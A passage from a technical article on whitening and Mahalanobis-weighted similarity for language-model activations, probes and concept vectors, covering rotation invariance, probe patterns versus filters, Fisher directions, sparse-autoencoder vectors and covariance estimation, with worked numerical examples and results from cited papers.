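| ZCA | (0.67, −0.33) | (−0.33, 0.67) |
| Cholesky | (0.75, 0) | (−0.60, 0.45) |

Every vector in the table has length 0.75, and in every row the cosine is −0.8.

This agreement is general. Let W₁ and W₂ be any two whitening matrices for the same Σ, and let Q = W₂W₁⁻¹, so that W₂ = QW₁. Then

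QᵀQ = (W₁ᵀ)⁻¹W₂ᵀW₂W₁⁻¹ = (W₁ᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹W₁⁻¹ = (W₁ᵀ)⁻¹W₁ᵀW₁W₁⁻¹ = I.

A matrix Q with QᵀQ = I is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and it preserves all dot products. Switching whitening methods therefore only rotates the whitened data, possibly with a reflection, and leaves every distance and cosine unchanged. A paper that reports only Mahalanobis distances or whitened cosines needs no justification for its choice of method.

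The choice of whitening matrix matters when someone interprets individual coordinates. ZCA whitening keeps each coordinate as close as possible to the original one. To prove this, Kessy and colleagues write the expected squared distance between a centred activation and its whitened version as a constant minus twice the sum of the covariances between matching coordinates. Every whitening matrix has the form QΣ^(−1/2), so that sum is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of QΣ^(1/2), which equals the sum of √λᵢBᵢᵢ, where B = UᵀQU. Since B, like Q, is a rotation or reflection, its diagonal entries cannot exceed 1, and the sum is largest when B = I, which makes Q = I as well. PCA whitening instead orders the coordinates by how much of the original variation each one captures, which is convenient for keeping only the first few.

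Another rotation produces coordinates that people can interpret. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied independent component analysis (ICA) to word embeddings. ICA starts from PCA-whitened data and looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. One of the resulting axes had high values for *cars* and *ferrari*, another for *dishes* and *noodles*, and *ferrari* was roughly the sum of an axis for cars and an axis for Italian things. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on embeddings of 50,000 words in each of seven languages and found largely the same axes in each. PCA whitening gave much less consistent axes. ICA only rotates the whitened data, so the whitened cosines are identical under both. Whitening evens out the variances and removes the correlations, but it doesn't reduce the data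 to noise. The cloud of points can still have spikes and clusters, and in these embeddings the spikes corresponded to meanings.

Some papers also use "whitening" for transformations outside this family. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) lists a variant that replaces Σ with Σ + μμᵀ, the matrix of average products without centring. This makes the average product matrix of the transformed activations the identity, but not their covariance matrix. The variant differs from the others by more than a rotation, so it can give different cosines. The difference is often small in high dimensions, because the average squared length of a transformed activation is d, the number of coordinates, and the mean contributes less than 1 to it. Feucht notes a similar uncentred matrix in ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model. ROME's derivation calls for the inverse of that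 matrix, not its inverse square root.

### Milder corrections

Full whitening is the strongest of several ways to correct an uneven cloud. The previous section covered two of the others, centring and standardizing. *Removing the top directions* deletes the part of each centred vector that lies along the longest few axes. Mu and Viswanath proposed this for word embeddings in 2018 and called it "all-but-the-top". *Partial whitening* weights by Σ raised to a power between −1 and 0, so long axes count for less than before but still for more than short ones. Researchers also use it to compare whole networks.

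The pair (10, 1) and (10, −1), with Σ = diag(100, 1), gives four different answers under these corrections:

| Correction | Weight of an axis with variance λ | Cosine | What no longer affects the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | 1 | 0.98 | the shared offset |
| Partial whitening with Σ^(−1/2) | 1/√λ | 0.82 | the offset and part of the inequality between axes |
| Standardizing | depends on the coordinates | 0 | the offset and the scale of each coordinate |
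| Full whitening | 1/λ | 0 | the offset, all inequality between axes and all correlations |
| Removing the longest axis | 0 if removed, otherwise 1 | −1 | the offset and everything along the removed axis |

Which of these answers is right depends on what the first coordinate represents, and we can't determine that from the geometry alone. A similarity of −1 is sensible if the coordinate only records whether a token is a full stop. If it records the topic of the text, 0.98 may be closer to a reader's judgment, and even full whitening would hide a similarity that matters.

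Removing directions is the only correction in the table that destroys information about an activation relative to the mean, because two activations that differ only along a removed direction become identical. Multiplying by the inverse matrix and adding back the mean undoes the other corrections, so they change only how much each direction counts. Removal also requires choosing how many directions to delete.

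Full whitening has the opposite weakness, because it gives the shortest axes the same importance as the longest, and in a trained network the shortest axes may contain little but noise. If one axis has a millionth of the variance of another, whitening multiplies squared differences along it by a million relative to the other. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024), which proposes a whitening method for word embeddings, lists this as a limitation because the method multiplies by the inverses of small singular values, and the embeddings of rare words are often far from converged even after long training. Having too few samples makes the amplification worse, since the estimates of the smallest variances are then unreliable.

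### Where the name comes from

Face-recognition researchers used the whitened cosine long before anyone applied it to language models. Their systems used principal component analysis to describe each photograph by its coordinates along the principal axes of a set of face images. Dividing each coordinate by the standard deviation along its axis and then taking the cosine is PCA whitening followed by ordinary cosine similarity. The name "Mahalanobis cosine" comes from this field and from the software that Bolme and colleagues described in *The CSU face identification evaluation system* (2003). The software gave researchers a shared implementation of standard algorithms against which to test new ones.

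Mahalanobis cosine similarity now has two conflicting definitions. The face-recognition measure weights by Σ⁻¹, while the version that Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte use to compare probes weights by Σ. The two can give results with opposite signs, so it is worth checking which matrix a paper's formula uses.

### Early results on sentence embeddings

Whitening became popular for language models in 2021, when Su and colleagues proposed BERT-whitening and Huang and colleagues published *WhiteningBERT*. Both groups wanted to compare sentences using models not trained for that purpose. The standard test is semantic textual similarity (STS), which measures how well a model's cosine similarities correlate with people's ratings of how close two sentences are in meaning.

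In *WhiteningBERT*, whitening raised the average score over seven STS tasks for four large models: from 61.8 to 68.2 for BERT, from 55.9 to 63.2 for ALBERT, from 57.6 to 67.4 for XLM, and from 39.4 to 67.6 for T5. The gap between the best and worst of the four shrank from 22 points to 5. Much of T5's apparent weakness therefore came from how the comparison weighted its directions. However, BERT and XLM each lost about a point on one of the seven tasks.

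A later paper, *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024), reproduced the gains on STS for some models but not others. On classification tasks, where a classifier learns to sort sentences into categories from their embeddings, whitening consistently made results worse, sometimes by a large margin.

Whitening is an invertible change of coordinates, so it cannot remove anything that a linear classifier could use. A classifier with weights w on the original vectors gives the same scores as one with weights (W⁻¹)ᵀw on the whitened vectors. The harm to classification must therefore come from how the classifier learns. A likely cause is the usual penalty on large weights. On the original vectors, using a short axis requires large weights, so the penalty favours the long axes. Whitening gives all axes the same variance, which removes this bias. If the short axes are mostly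 noise, the classifier then fits more of that noise.

### A test on association measures

*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) examines how whitening affects the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), a widely used measure of social bias. WEAT gives each word a score, for example its average cosine with pleasant words minus its average cosine with unpleasant words. It compares the scores of two groups of words, such as flowers and insects. The effect size is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores over both groups. Shrinking all cosine differences by the same factor would leave the effect size unchanged, so an uneven spread of embeddings matters only when it affects some words more than others.

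Ono and colleagues tested seven models: the static word embeddings GloVe and word2vec, the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and two SimCSE models. SimCSE is a *contrastive* training method, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes other vectors apart. For each model they estimated a mean and a ZCA whitening matrix from up to 100,000 words or sentences, then applied them to the words in the tests. They measured the average cosine of 2,000 random vectors before and after whitening. They also measured how closely cosines followed human ratings on two sets of word pairs (WordSim-353 and SimLex-999) and one set of sentence pairs (STS-B). The last three columns give the change in rank correlation with those ratings.

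| Model | Mean cosine, before → after | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 → 0.001 | +0.358 | +0.314 | +0.168 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 → 0.001 | +0.113 | +0.191 | −0.002 |
| BERT | 0.821 → 0.002 | +0.098 | +0.054 | −0.055 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 → 0.001 | −0.004 | −0.029 | −0.034 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 → 0.001 | +0.016 | +0.009 | −0.055 |
| GloVe | 0.192 → 0.040 | +0.109 | +0.083 | +0.039 |
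| word2vec | 0.059 → 0.013 | −0.025 | +0.027 | −0.023 |

The large fall in the mean cosine is not evidence that the vectors represent meaning better. Centred vectors add up to zero, so the average dot product over all pairs, including each vector with itself, is also zero. The average cosine after whitening is therefore close to zero unless the vectors' lengths vary a great deal. Shuffling GPT-2's vocabulary, so that "dog" received the vector for "Tuesday" and so on, would make the vectors useless but leave the mean cosine after whitening at 0.001.

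The number of dimensions also largely determines the spread of the cosines after whitening. For whitened vectors of equal length in d dimensions, the average squared cosine of two independent vectors is 1/d, so the standard deviation is about 1/√d. Ono and colleagues describe GPT-2 as regaining variation between pairs because the standard deviation of its cosines rose from 0.003 to 0.042, but the formula already gives 0.036 for GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The models with 768 dimensions all ended between 0.041 and 0.048, GloVe with 100 dimensions ended at 0.113 against a predicted 0.100, and word2vec with 300 ended at 0.067 against 0.058.

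Agreement with human ratings is evidence of how well a model captures meaning, and it doesn't always improve when whitening lowers the mean cosine. SimCSE-BERT's mean cosine fell from 0.386 to 0.001, but its agreement with the sentence ratings also fell, from 0.840 to 0.786. Its changes on the word pairs were too small to distinguish from chance. In contrast, GPT-2's correlation with the SimLex-999 ratings rose from 0.097 to 0.411, which is close to the other models. Ono and colleagues suggest that the SimCSE models did worse on STS-B because the text used to estimate the covariance differed from their training text. Another possibility is that contrastive training had already arranged the variances usefully, and whitening partly undid this.

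Of the 70 association results, from ten tests on each of seven models, 12 lost significance, 10 gained it and 48 kept the same status. Eight of the 12 results that lost significance came from tests about race. In GPT-2, the effect size for associating musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones went from −0.87 to 1.05. In GloVe, the effect size in one test for associating European-American names with pleasant words and African-American names with unpleasant ones fell from 0.95 to 0.24.

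It is unclear whether the new results are better. The instruments-and-weapons association emerged in GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa after whitening, and Ono and colleagues take this as a sign that the original geometry had hidden it, since people show this association reliably. But all ten tests, including those about race, correspond to well-established findings in people. Judged by agreement with those findings, whitening lost 12 results and gained 10. It also removed the instruments-and-weapons association from SimCSE-RoBERTa, reducing the effect size from 1.47 to 0.15. The experiment provides no other standard for deciding which associations a model ought to contain. Ono and colleagues did not compare the whitened scores with measurements of people's implicit associations, and they recommend publishing whitened and unwhitened scores side by side.

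The initial mean cosine also does not predict how much whitening will change a conclusion. RoBERTa started at 0.954 and only one of its ten results changed status, while word2vec started at 0.059 and three did. The effect depends on where the tested words lie relative to the long axes of the cloud, which an average over random pairs does not measure.

### When whitening helped

Full whitening may often be more than a model needs. Parupudi did not test full whitening, but in the models with uneven clouds, removing only the longest axis gave over two fifths of the gain from removing ten. Switching to the best alternative measure for each dataset helped less than removing ten axes. Comparing the rank order of coordinates gave nearly all of that smaller gain on its own, and it doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix.

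No correction made up for a lack of suitable training. Cosine averaged 0.602 on Parupudi's models with evenly spread clouds, most of which were trained for comparing sentences, and 0.417 on the uneven ones after ten axes were removed. Ono and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Whitening helped GPT-2 most, and it also helped RoBERTa, BERT and GloVe on word pairs. It did little for word2vec, whose cloud was already fairly even. It had no measurable effect on the SimCSE models on word pairs and made them worse on sentences. Whitening therefore works best when the model wasn't trained for cosine comparisons, its variance lies mostly along a few axes, and the task is to judge similarity. A language model's internal activations often meet the first two conditions.

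It is less clear how much of the benefit requires the full covariance matrix. Ono and colleagues compared whitened vectors with raw ones, so their gains combine the effects of centring, rescaling and removing correlations. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring and standardizing helped even without using correlations. A researcher who reports that whitening improved a similarity measure should therefore also report results for centred and for standardized vectors, using independently labelled pairs.

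## Why activations and probes need opposite weightings

The whitened cosine weights by Σ⁻¹, which suits activations and concept vectors. Probes need weighting by Σ instead, because they respond differently to a change of coordinates. If the activations stretch in some direction, a probe's weights in that direction must shrink to keep its scores the same. The two weightings are easy to confuse because either formula runs on either kind of vector without an error.

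### Deriving the weightings from invariance

Suppose an invertible matrix A replaces every activation x by Ax. A concept vector d is a difference between activations, so it becomes Ad, and the covariance matrix becomes AΣAᵀ. To keep its scores, a probe w must become a vector w′ with w′ᵀAx = wᵀx for every x. This requires Aᵀw′ = w, so

w′ = A⁻ᵀw.

For two centred activations (or two concept vectors) x and y, A cancels from xᵀΣ⁻¹y, just as it does from Mahalanobis distance. For two probes w and v, A cancels if we weight by the covariance itself:

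(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)(A⁻ᵀv) = wᵀA⁻¹AΣAᵀA⁻ᵀv = wᵀΣv.

If we weight the probes by the inverse covariance instead, the result is

(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(A⁻ᵀv) = wᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹Σ⁻¹(AᵀA)⁻¹v,

which equals wᵀΣ⁻¹v for all probes only if AᵀA is the identity, meaning that A is a rotation or reflection. Weighting activations by Σ fails in the same way. The product of a probe and a concept vector, wᵀd, needs no matrix at all. It is the amount by which adding d to an activation raises the probe's score, and it is the same in all coordinates.

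Invariance determines whether to use a covariance matrix or its inverse, but not which covariance to use, because the calculations work equally well for the total and the within-class covariance.

### MCS is the correlation between two probes' scores

Dividing wᵀΣv by the corresponding lengths gives the Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) of two probes:

MCS(w, v) = wᵀΣv / (√(wᵀΣw) · √(vᵀΣv)).

This is the Pearson correlation of the two probes' scores. The scores of a probe w have variance wᵀΣw, and the same averaging gives wᵀΣv as the covariance between the scores of w and v. Dividing this covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation, which is the formula above. The proof does not assume that the data are Gaussian. Because MCS is this correlation, one can compute it without building Σ, by running both probes on the data and correlating their scores.

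Take Σ = diag(100, 1) and the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.80, so they look nearly opposite. Their MCS is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. Four inputs with this covariance show why:

| Activation | Score from (1, 3) | Score from (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 13 | 7 |
| (10, −1) | 7 | 13 |
| (−10, 1) | −7 | −13 |
| (−10, −1) | −13 | −7 |

The probes' scores have the same sign for each activation. The probes weight the second coordinate differently, but that coordinate varies so little across activations that the scores depend mostly on the first.

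Now divide the first coordinate of every activation by 10. To keep their scores, the probes must become (10, 3) and (10, −3), and the covariance matrix becomes the identity. The three possible cosines change as follows:

| Weighting of the two probes | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary cosine) | −0.80 | 0.83 |
| Σ⁻¹ | −1.00 | 0.83 |
| Σ (MCS) | 0.83 | 0.83 |

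In the original coordinates, the cosine weighted by Σ⁻¹ is even further from the correlation of the scores than the ordinary cosine, because it gives the most weight to the coordinate that matters least to the scores. Ying and colleagues note that their formula reverses the weighting in Mahalanobis distance because probes belong to the dual space, the space of functions that assign scores to points.

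Two probes can have a high MCS without detecting the same concept. Suppose that in the four inputs above, the second coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The probe (1, 3) then has an AUROC of 0.75 and the probe (1, −3) one of 0.25, so the first tends to rank true statements above false ones and the second tends to do the opposite. Their scores still correlate at 0.83 because both respond mainly to the first coordinate, which is unrelated to truth. Ying and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each probe with a reference probe trained on the task of interest, and the resulting MCS closely predicts how well the probe transfers to that task.

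### Patterns and filters

A probe's weights show how to compute a score from activations, but they can be a poor guide to how the activations change with the score. Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where a mental process takes place. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut the wrong tissue.

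A simple example has two measurement channels. Channel 1 records a signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as a heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Channel 2's weight is equal in magnitude to channel 1's even though channel 2 contains none of the signal. A probe for truth in a language model could likewise put a large weight on a direction that carries only the topic of a sentence, because doing so subtracts the topic's influence from another direction.

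Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a *filter*. They contrast it with a *pattern*, which describes how strongly each channel reflects the extracted signal. For a single probe w, the pattern is

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw).

Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. Dividing it by the variance of the score gives the slope of a linear regression of that coordinate on the score, so a is the average change in the activation per unit increase in the score. In the heartbeat example, the score is the signal itself. If the signal and the disturbance are uncorrelated, channel 2 has zero covariance with the score, and the pattern is (1, 0).

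A probe can even weight an uninformative channel more heavily than an informative one. In a second example, two Gaussian classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and their shared covariance matrix has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). The class means differ only in the first coordinate, but the best probe is proportional to (1, 2). Its scores correlate with the class label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone. Multiplying (1, 2) by the covariance matrix gives (0.42, 0), so the pattern is again nonzero only in the first coordinate.

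Haufe and colleagues then simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels and a known signal pattern. The weights of an unregularized classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalizing large weights raised this to 0.76, but converting the weights to patterns gave correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. They also tested the method on recordings from 59 scalp electrodes. Electrical activity spreads linearly from its source to the scalp, so a single compact source should be able to explain a genuine pattern. For five components of the recordings, the correlation with the best-fitting source was at least 0.96 for every pattern and at most 0.56 for every filter.

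Haufe and colleagues often see filters from the same person differ quite a lot within a single session, while the patterns stay fairly stable. Filters depend on the noise, which varies more than the signal. Two probes trained on different datasets may therefore have a low ordinary cosine because they cancel different noise. This makes a low cosine weak evidence that the model represents a concept differently in the two datasets.

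If a probe has not fully removed the noise, the pattern computed from it will include directions related to the noise. A pattern also includes anything that varies with the probe's score. If the true statements in a dataset are also the more familiar ones, even a perfect truth probe's pattern will include familiarity.

### One quantity in two spaces

Patterns are displacements in activation space, so the whitened cosine is the right way to compare them. For the patterns of probes w and v, the numerator is

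(Σw)ᵀΣ⁻¹(Σv) = wᵀΣv,

where the positive scale factors do not matter because they cancel from the cosine. The same step applies to the lengths in the denominator. The MCS of two probes therefore equals the whitened cosine of their patterns. In the other direction, the whitened cosine of two concept vectors d and e equals the MCS of the probes Σ⁻¹d and Σ⁻¹e.

For the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3), the patterns are proportional to (100, 3) and (100, −3). Ordinary cosine similarity is −0.80 for the probes and nearly 1 for the patterns, although the two pairs correspond to the same two scores. The similarity is 0.83 for both pairs when each is weighted correctly.

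The two similarities agree because whitening maps a probe and its pattern to the same vector. A whitening matrix W sends the pattern Σw to WΣw and, by the invariance argument, the probe w to W⁻ᵀw. These two vectors are equal because WΣWᵀ is the identity, so WΣ = W⁻ᵀ. The ordinary cosine between two whitened probes is therefore also the cosine between their whitened patterns. One should whiten the activations with W but convert existing probes with W⁻ᵀ, because applying W to a probe gives the wrong weighting.

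Park, Choe and Veitch use a similar pair of opposite weightings for a language model's activations and its unembedding vectors, which score output tokens. They bring the two into a common space by multiplying one kind by the inverse square root of the unembedding covariance and the other by the square root of that covariance, as Nguyen and Leng (2025) explain in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*.

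### From a concept vector to a probe

Let δ be the difference between two class means, and let Σ_w be the within-class covariance. Many researchers use δ itself as a probe. The probe with the highest signal-to-noise ratio is instead the *Fisher direction*, Σ_w⁻¹δ. To prove this, write the signal-to-noise ratio of a probe w as

s = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣ_w w),

and substitute u = Σ_w^(1/2)w and q = Σ_w^(−1/2)δ. This gives s = uᵀq/‖u‖, the length of q multiplied by the cosine of the angle between u and q. The maximum comes when u points along q, which means that w is proportional to Σ_w⁻¹δ. The maximum value is the length of q,

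√(δᵀΣ_w⁻¹δ),

which is the *Fisher distance*. It is also the Mahalanobis distance between the class means.

In the two-class example from Haufe and colleagues, δ is (3, 0) and the Fisher direction is proportional to (1, 2). Using δ as the probe gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.97, while the Fisher direction gives 4.63. The two directions are the same only when δ lies along an axis of the within-class cloud, which is always true if the cloud is round.

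The difference of means and the Fisher direction are a pattern and its filter, because multiplying Σ_w⁻¹δ by Σ_w gives back δ. The total covariance leads to the same result. For two classes of equal size, as Ying and colleagues use in their proofs, it is Σ_w + ¼δδᵀ, and multiplying it by the Fisher direction gives

(Σ_w + ¼δδᵀ)Σ_w⁻¹δ = (1 + ¼δᵀΣ_w⁻¹δ)δ,

which is also proportional to δ. For classes of unequal size, only the factor ¼ changes. Computing the pattern of a Fisher probe therefore tells a researcher nothing beyond the difference of means, as Haufe and colleagues point out. The exact equivalence does not hold for regularized probes, whose patterns can differ from δ.

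*Mass-mean probing* makes the conversion explicit. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, look for a truth direction in Meta's LLaMA-2 models by using simple statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China." They take the difference δ between the mean activations of true and false statements, then score a centred activation x in one of two ways:

- δᵀx, which uses the concept vector directly as a probe
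- δᵀΣ_w⁻¹x, which uses the Fisher direction.

Mass-mean probing uses the Fisher direction only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. If the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the log odds that a statement is true are δᵀΣ_w⁻¹x plus a constant, so logistic regression with unlimited data would also find the Fisher direction. The advantage of mass-mean probing is that it keeps the concept vector δ separate from the probe. δ estimates how truth changes the activations, and multiplying it by Σ_w⁻¹ adapts it for classifying a particular dataset.

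On other datasets, Marks and Tegmark use δ without the correction, and in the two larger models it classifies about as well as logistic regression. One possible reason is that the inverse covariance is tuned to cancel the noise in the training data, and the new data may have different noise. When two datasets share a signal but contain different noise, Haufe and colleagues suggest keeping the pattern from the old data and computing a new filter from the covariance of the new data. This requires no new labels, because the total covariance gives the same direction as the within-class covariance if δ is the same in both datasets.

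### A difference of means as both probe and steering vector

A difference of means is the hardest case for the rule because researchers use the same vector both to detect a concept and to steer a model. They should weight by Σ⁻¹ to compare two such vectors as displacements added to activations, and by Σ to compare the scores that activations get when projected onto each vector. With Σ = diag(100, 1), for example, the vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a similarity of almost −1 as displacements but 0.83 as probes. A paper that reports one similarity for vectors with both uses should say which use it refers to.

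MCS also cannot remove every effect of the coordinates from such a probe. If a researcher recomputes the difference of means after replacing x by Ax, the result is Aδ, whereas a probe that kept the old scores would be A⁻ᵀδ. The recomputed probe therefore gives different scores, and any comparison that involves it can change too. The Fisher direction does not have this problem. In the new coordinates it is

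(AΣ_wAᵀ)⁻¹Aδ = A⁻ᵀΣ_w⁻¹δ,

which is how a probe should change.

For steering, the theory favours the pattern over the filter. Suppose we want to raise a probe's score by a fixed amount while moving the activation as little as possible relative to the spread of the data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

wᵀd ≤ √(wᵀΣw) · √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d),

with equality when d points along Σw. The pattern is therefore the displacement with the smallest Mahalanobis length for a given change in score. For the probe (1, 3) in the example, raising the score by one standard deviation takes a Mahalanobis distance of 1 along the pattern, but 3.1 along the probe's own weights. Steering along the weights can push activations to places where the model rarely operates.

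Marks and Tegmark tested steering by adding a vector to the activations of false statements and subtracting it from those of true ones. They then measured how far the model's judgement moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as confidently as real true ones, or the reverse. With vectors from statements about cities, the results were:

| Model and change | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
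|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, true to false | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, false to true | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, true to false | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The difference of means had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons across four training sets of true and false statements. The gap was large throughout the 13-billion-parameter model but often small in the 70-billion-parameter one. Nguyen and Leng cite a similar result from Li and colleagues, who had much less success steering a model towards truthful answers with probe weights than with activation differences.

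Marks and Tegmark's scaling of their vectors probably exaggerates the gap. They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement's activation would give the same probe score as the average true statement's. For the difference of means, this gives δ itself. For a logistic regression probe w, it gives (wᵀδ/‖w‖²)w, which is the projection of δ onto w and is shorter than δ unless the two are parallel. Some of the weakness of logistic regression may therefore come from the length of its vector rather than its direction. Comparing w with its pattern Σw, with both scaled to produce the same change in score, would test the theory more directly.

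Steering a model with a pattern can also fail, because the pattern only shows which changes in activation accompany a score, and the model may not use those changes to produce its answer.

### The encoder and decoder of a sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or *feature*, has two vectors. The encoder vector e_i determines how strongly the feature responds to an activation, and the decoder vector d_i is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction:

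f_i = max(0, e_i·x + b_i), x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b_i and c are learned constants. The encoder vector acts as a probe and the decoder vector is a displacement, so encoder vectors need Σ and decoder vectors need Σ⁻¹. Cain reaches the part of this that concerns displacements by writing an activation as a weighted sum of feature vectors. Replacing every activation x by Ax multiplies each feature vector by A, which changes the ordinary angles between features but not how strongly each one is active.

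MCS gives the correlation of two features' scores before the maximum in the encoder formula sets negative values to zero. Two features can have closely correlated scores but rarely be active together if one needs a much higher score to become active. Correlating f₁ and f₂ directly is a better way to learn whether the features are active on the same inputs.

A feature's decoder vector also need not equal the pattern of its encoder vector. When several scores are correlated, Haufe and colleagues' general formula for the patterns is ΣWS⁻¹, where the columns of W are now the probes and S is the covariance matrix of their scores. The factor S⁻¹ separates the contributions of scores that rise and fall together. A decoder has to make a similar separation because it adds up the contributions of all the active features. If a feature for French text is usually active along with one for accented letters,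 the French feature's single-probe pattern Σe will include some of the change caused by accents, while its decoder vector can exclude that part because the other feature's decoder vector supplies it.

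## Estimating the covariance

The formulas above assume that Σ is known, but in practice a researcher has to choose which activations Σ should describe and then estimate it from a finite sample. The choice can change which of two pairs of activations looks more similar. With too few samples, whitening makes every pair equally similar, regardless of the data.

### Choosing the reference data

How much representations vary along a direction depends on the texts used to estimate Σ. If all the texts are film reviews, their topic varies little, so Σ⁻¹ gives differences in topic a large weight. With general web text, that weight would be smaller. The texts should therefore resemble the ones the conclusion is about. Ying and colleagues compute a separate Σ for each dataset they transfer a probe to, because they want to predict how the probe behaves on that dataset. A claim about a model in general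 needs a broader sample.

The estimate also depends on the choice of tokens. Averages over many tokens vary less than single tokens, so a covariance estimated from single tokens is wrong for averaged activations. Massive activations are a particular problem. Suppose that one token in a hundred has a value of 1,000 in some coordinate, while the other tokens vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the coordinate is then about 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900. Whitening divides the coordinate by almost 100, so it contributes very little to comparisons between ordinary tokens. Leaving the rare token out of the sample avoids this.

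Σ should also be estimated at the same layer as the vectors. The residual stream has the same number of coordinates at every layer, so using another layer's covariance won't raise an error.

The choice between total and within-class covariance remains even when the texts, tokens and layer are fixed. Take two classes of equal size with within-class covariance diag(1, 4), whose means are 8 apart along the first coordinate. The gap between the classes adds 8²/4 = 16 to the first variance, so the total covariance is diag(17, 4). We can now ask whether the concept vector (1, 1) is more similar to (1, 0) or to (0, 1):

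| Measure | (1, 1) and (1, 0) | (1, 1) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Whitened cosine, within-class covariance | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Whitened cosine, total covariance | 0.44 | 0.90 |

The within-class covariance scales a difference by the variation among examples of the same class. The total covariance also includes the gap between the classes, so using it gives the first coordinate much less weight.

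For distances between classes, the total covariance is usually a poor choice. Let δ be the difference between the class means and Δ the Fisher distance. By the calculation in the previous section, the total covariance multiplied by the Fisher direction is (1 + ¼Δ²)δ, so the squared distance between the means under the total covariance is

Δ² / (1 + ¼Δ²).

Under the total covariance, the squared distance between two equally large classes is always below 4, so the distance is always below 2, however well a probe separates them. In the example, the distance is 8 with the within-class covariance and 1.94 with the total covariance.

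For probes, the total covariance gives the correlation between their scores over all the data, and the within-class covariance gives the correlation among examples of the same class. Ying and colleagues use the total covariance because it predicts transfer better than the within-class covariance.

### What happens with too few samples

A set of n centred points spans at most n − 1 dimensions. It spans exactly n − 1 if the layer has at least n − 1 coordinates and there are no coincidences such as duplicate points. When the layer has more than n − 1 coordinates, Σ has no inverse. The pseudoinverse, the usual substitute, can still whiten the points within the space they span.

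To see the result, let X be a matrix with one row per centred point and one column for each of the n − 1 dimensions they span. Then Σ = XᵀX/n, and the dot products of all pairs of whitened points form the matrix

XΣ⁻¹Xᵀ = nX(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ = nP,

where P projects lists of n numbers onto the space spanned by the columns of X. Each column sums to zero because the points are centred. There are n − 1 independent columns, so together they span every list of n numbers that sums to zero. Projecting onto that space simply subtracts the average, so P has 1 − 1/n on its diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Every whitened point therefore has squared length n − 1, and every pair has dot product −1. It follows that

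- every pair has a cosine of −1/(n − 1)
- every pair is √(2n) apart.

These numbers do not depend on the original data. Three points always become an equilateral triangle, and four become a regular tetrahedron. If we whiten the activations of 1,000 prompts with their own covariance in a layer with 4,096 coordinates, every pair has a cosine of −0.001, even pairs of near-identical prompts. Someone who did not know the theorem might conclude that the model represents all the prompts independently. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes a related objection to reports that concepts are orthogonal.

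Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, prove this result and show that the distortion begins well before the number of dimensions d reaches n − 1. When d is below n − 1, the squared lengths of the whitened points average d, and none can exceed n − 1. The average is therefore half the maximum when d is half of n − 1, and it equals the maximum at the collapse, when d = n − 1.

The same proof implies that a probe can perfectly separate the n points under any labelling, even a random one. The columns of X span every list that sums to zero, so for any scores we choose, some probe gives the points those scores, up to an added constant. Pires and Branco demonstrate this in two dimensions. They chose a pattern in advance and found a projection of 400 face photographs, each with 10,304 pixels, that reproduced it.

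### The loss for learning

One can undo whitening only with the whitening matrix, so a network that trains on the whitened points alone cannot recover the original variances.

Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) analyse how this affects learning in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*. They consider networks with a fully connected first layer whose random starting weights favour no direction. Each step of gradient descent changes these weights by a combination of training inputs, so the layer's response to any input changes only through dot products between inputs. They prove that, given the training labels, the network's predictions depend on the inputs only through the table of these dot products. They whiten without centring, so when there are no more samples than dimensions, the dot product of every pair of different inputs becomes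 exactly 0 and the table contains no information about the data.

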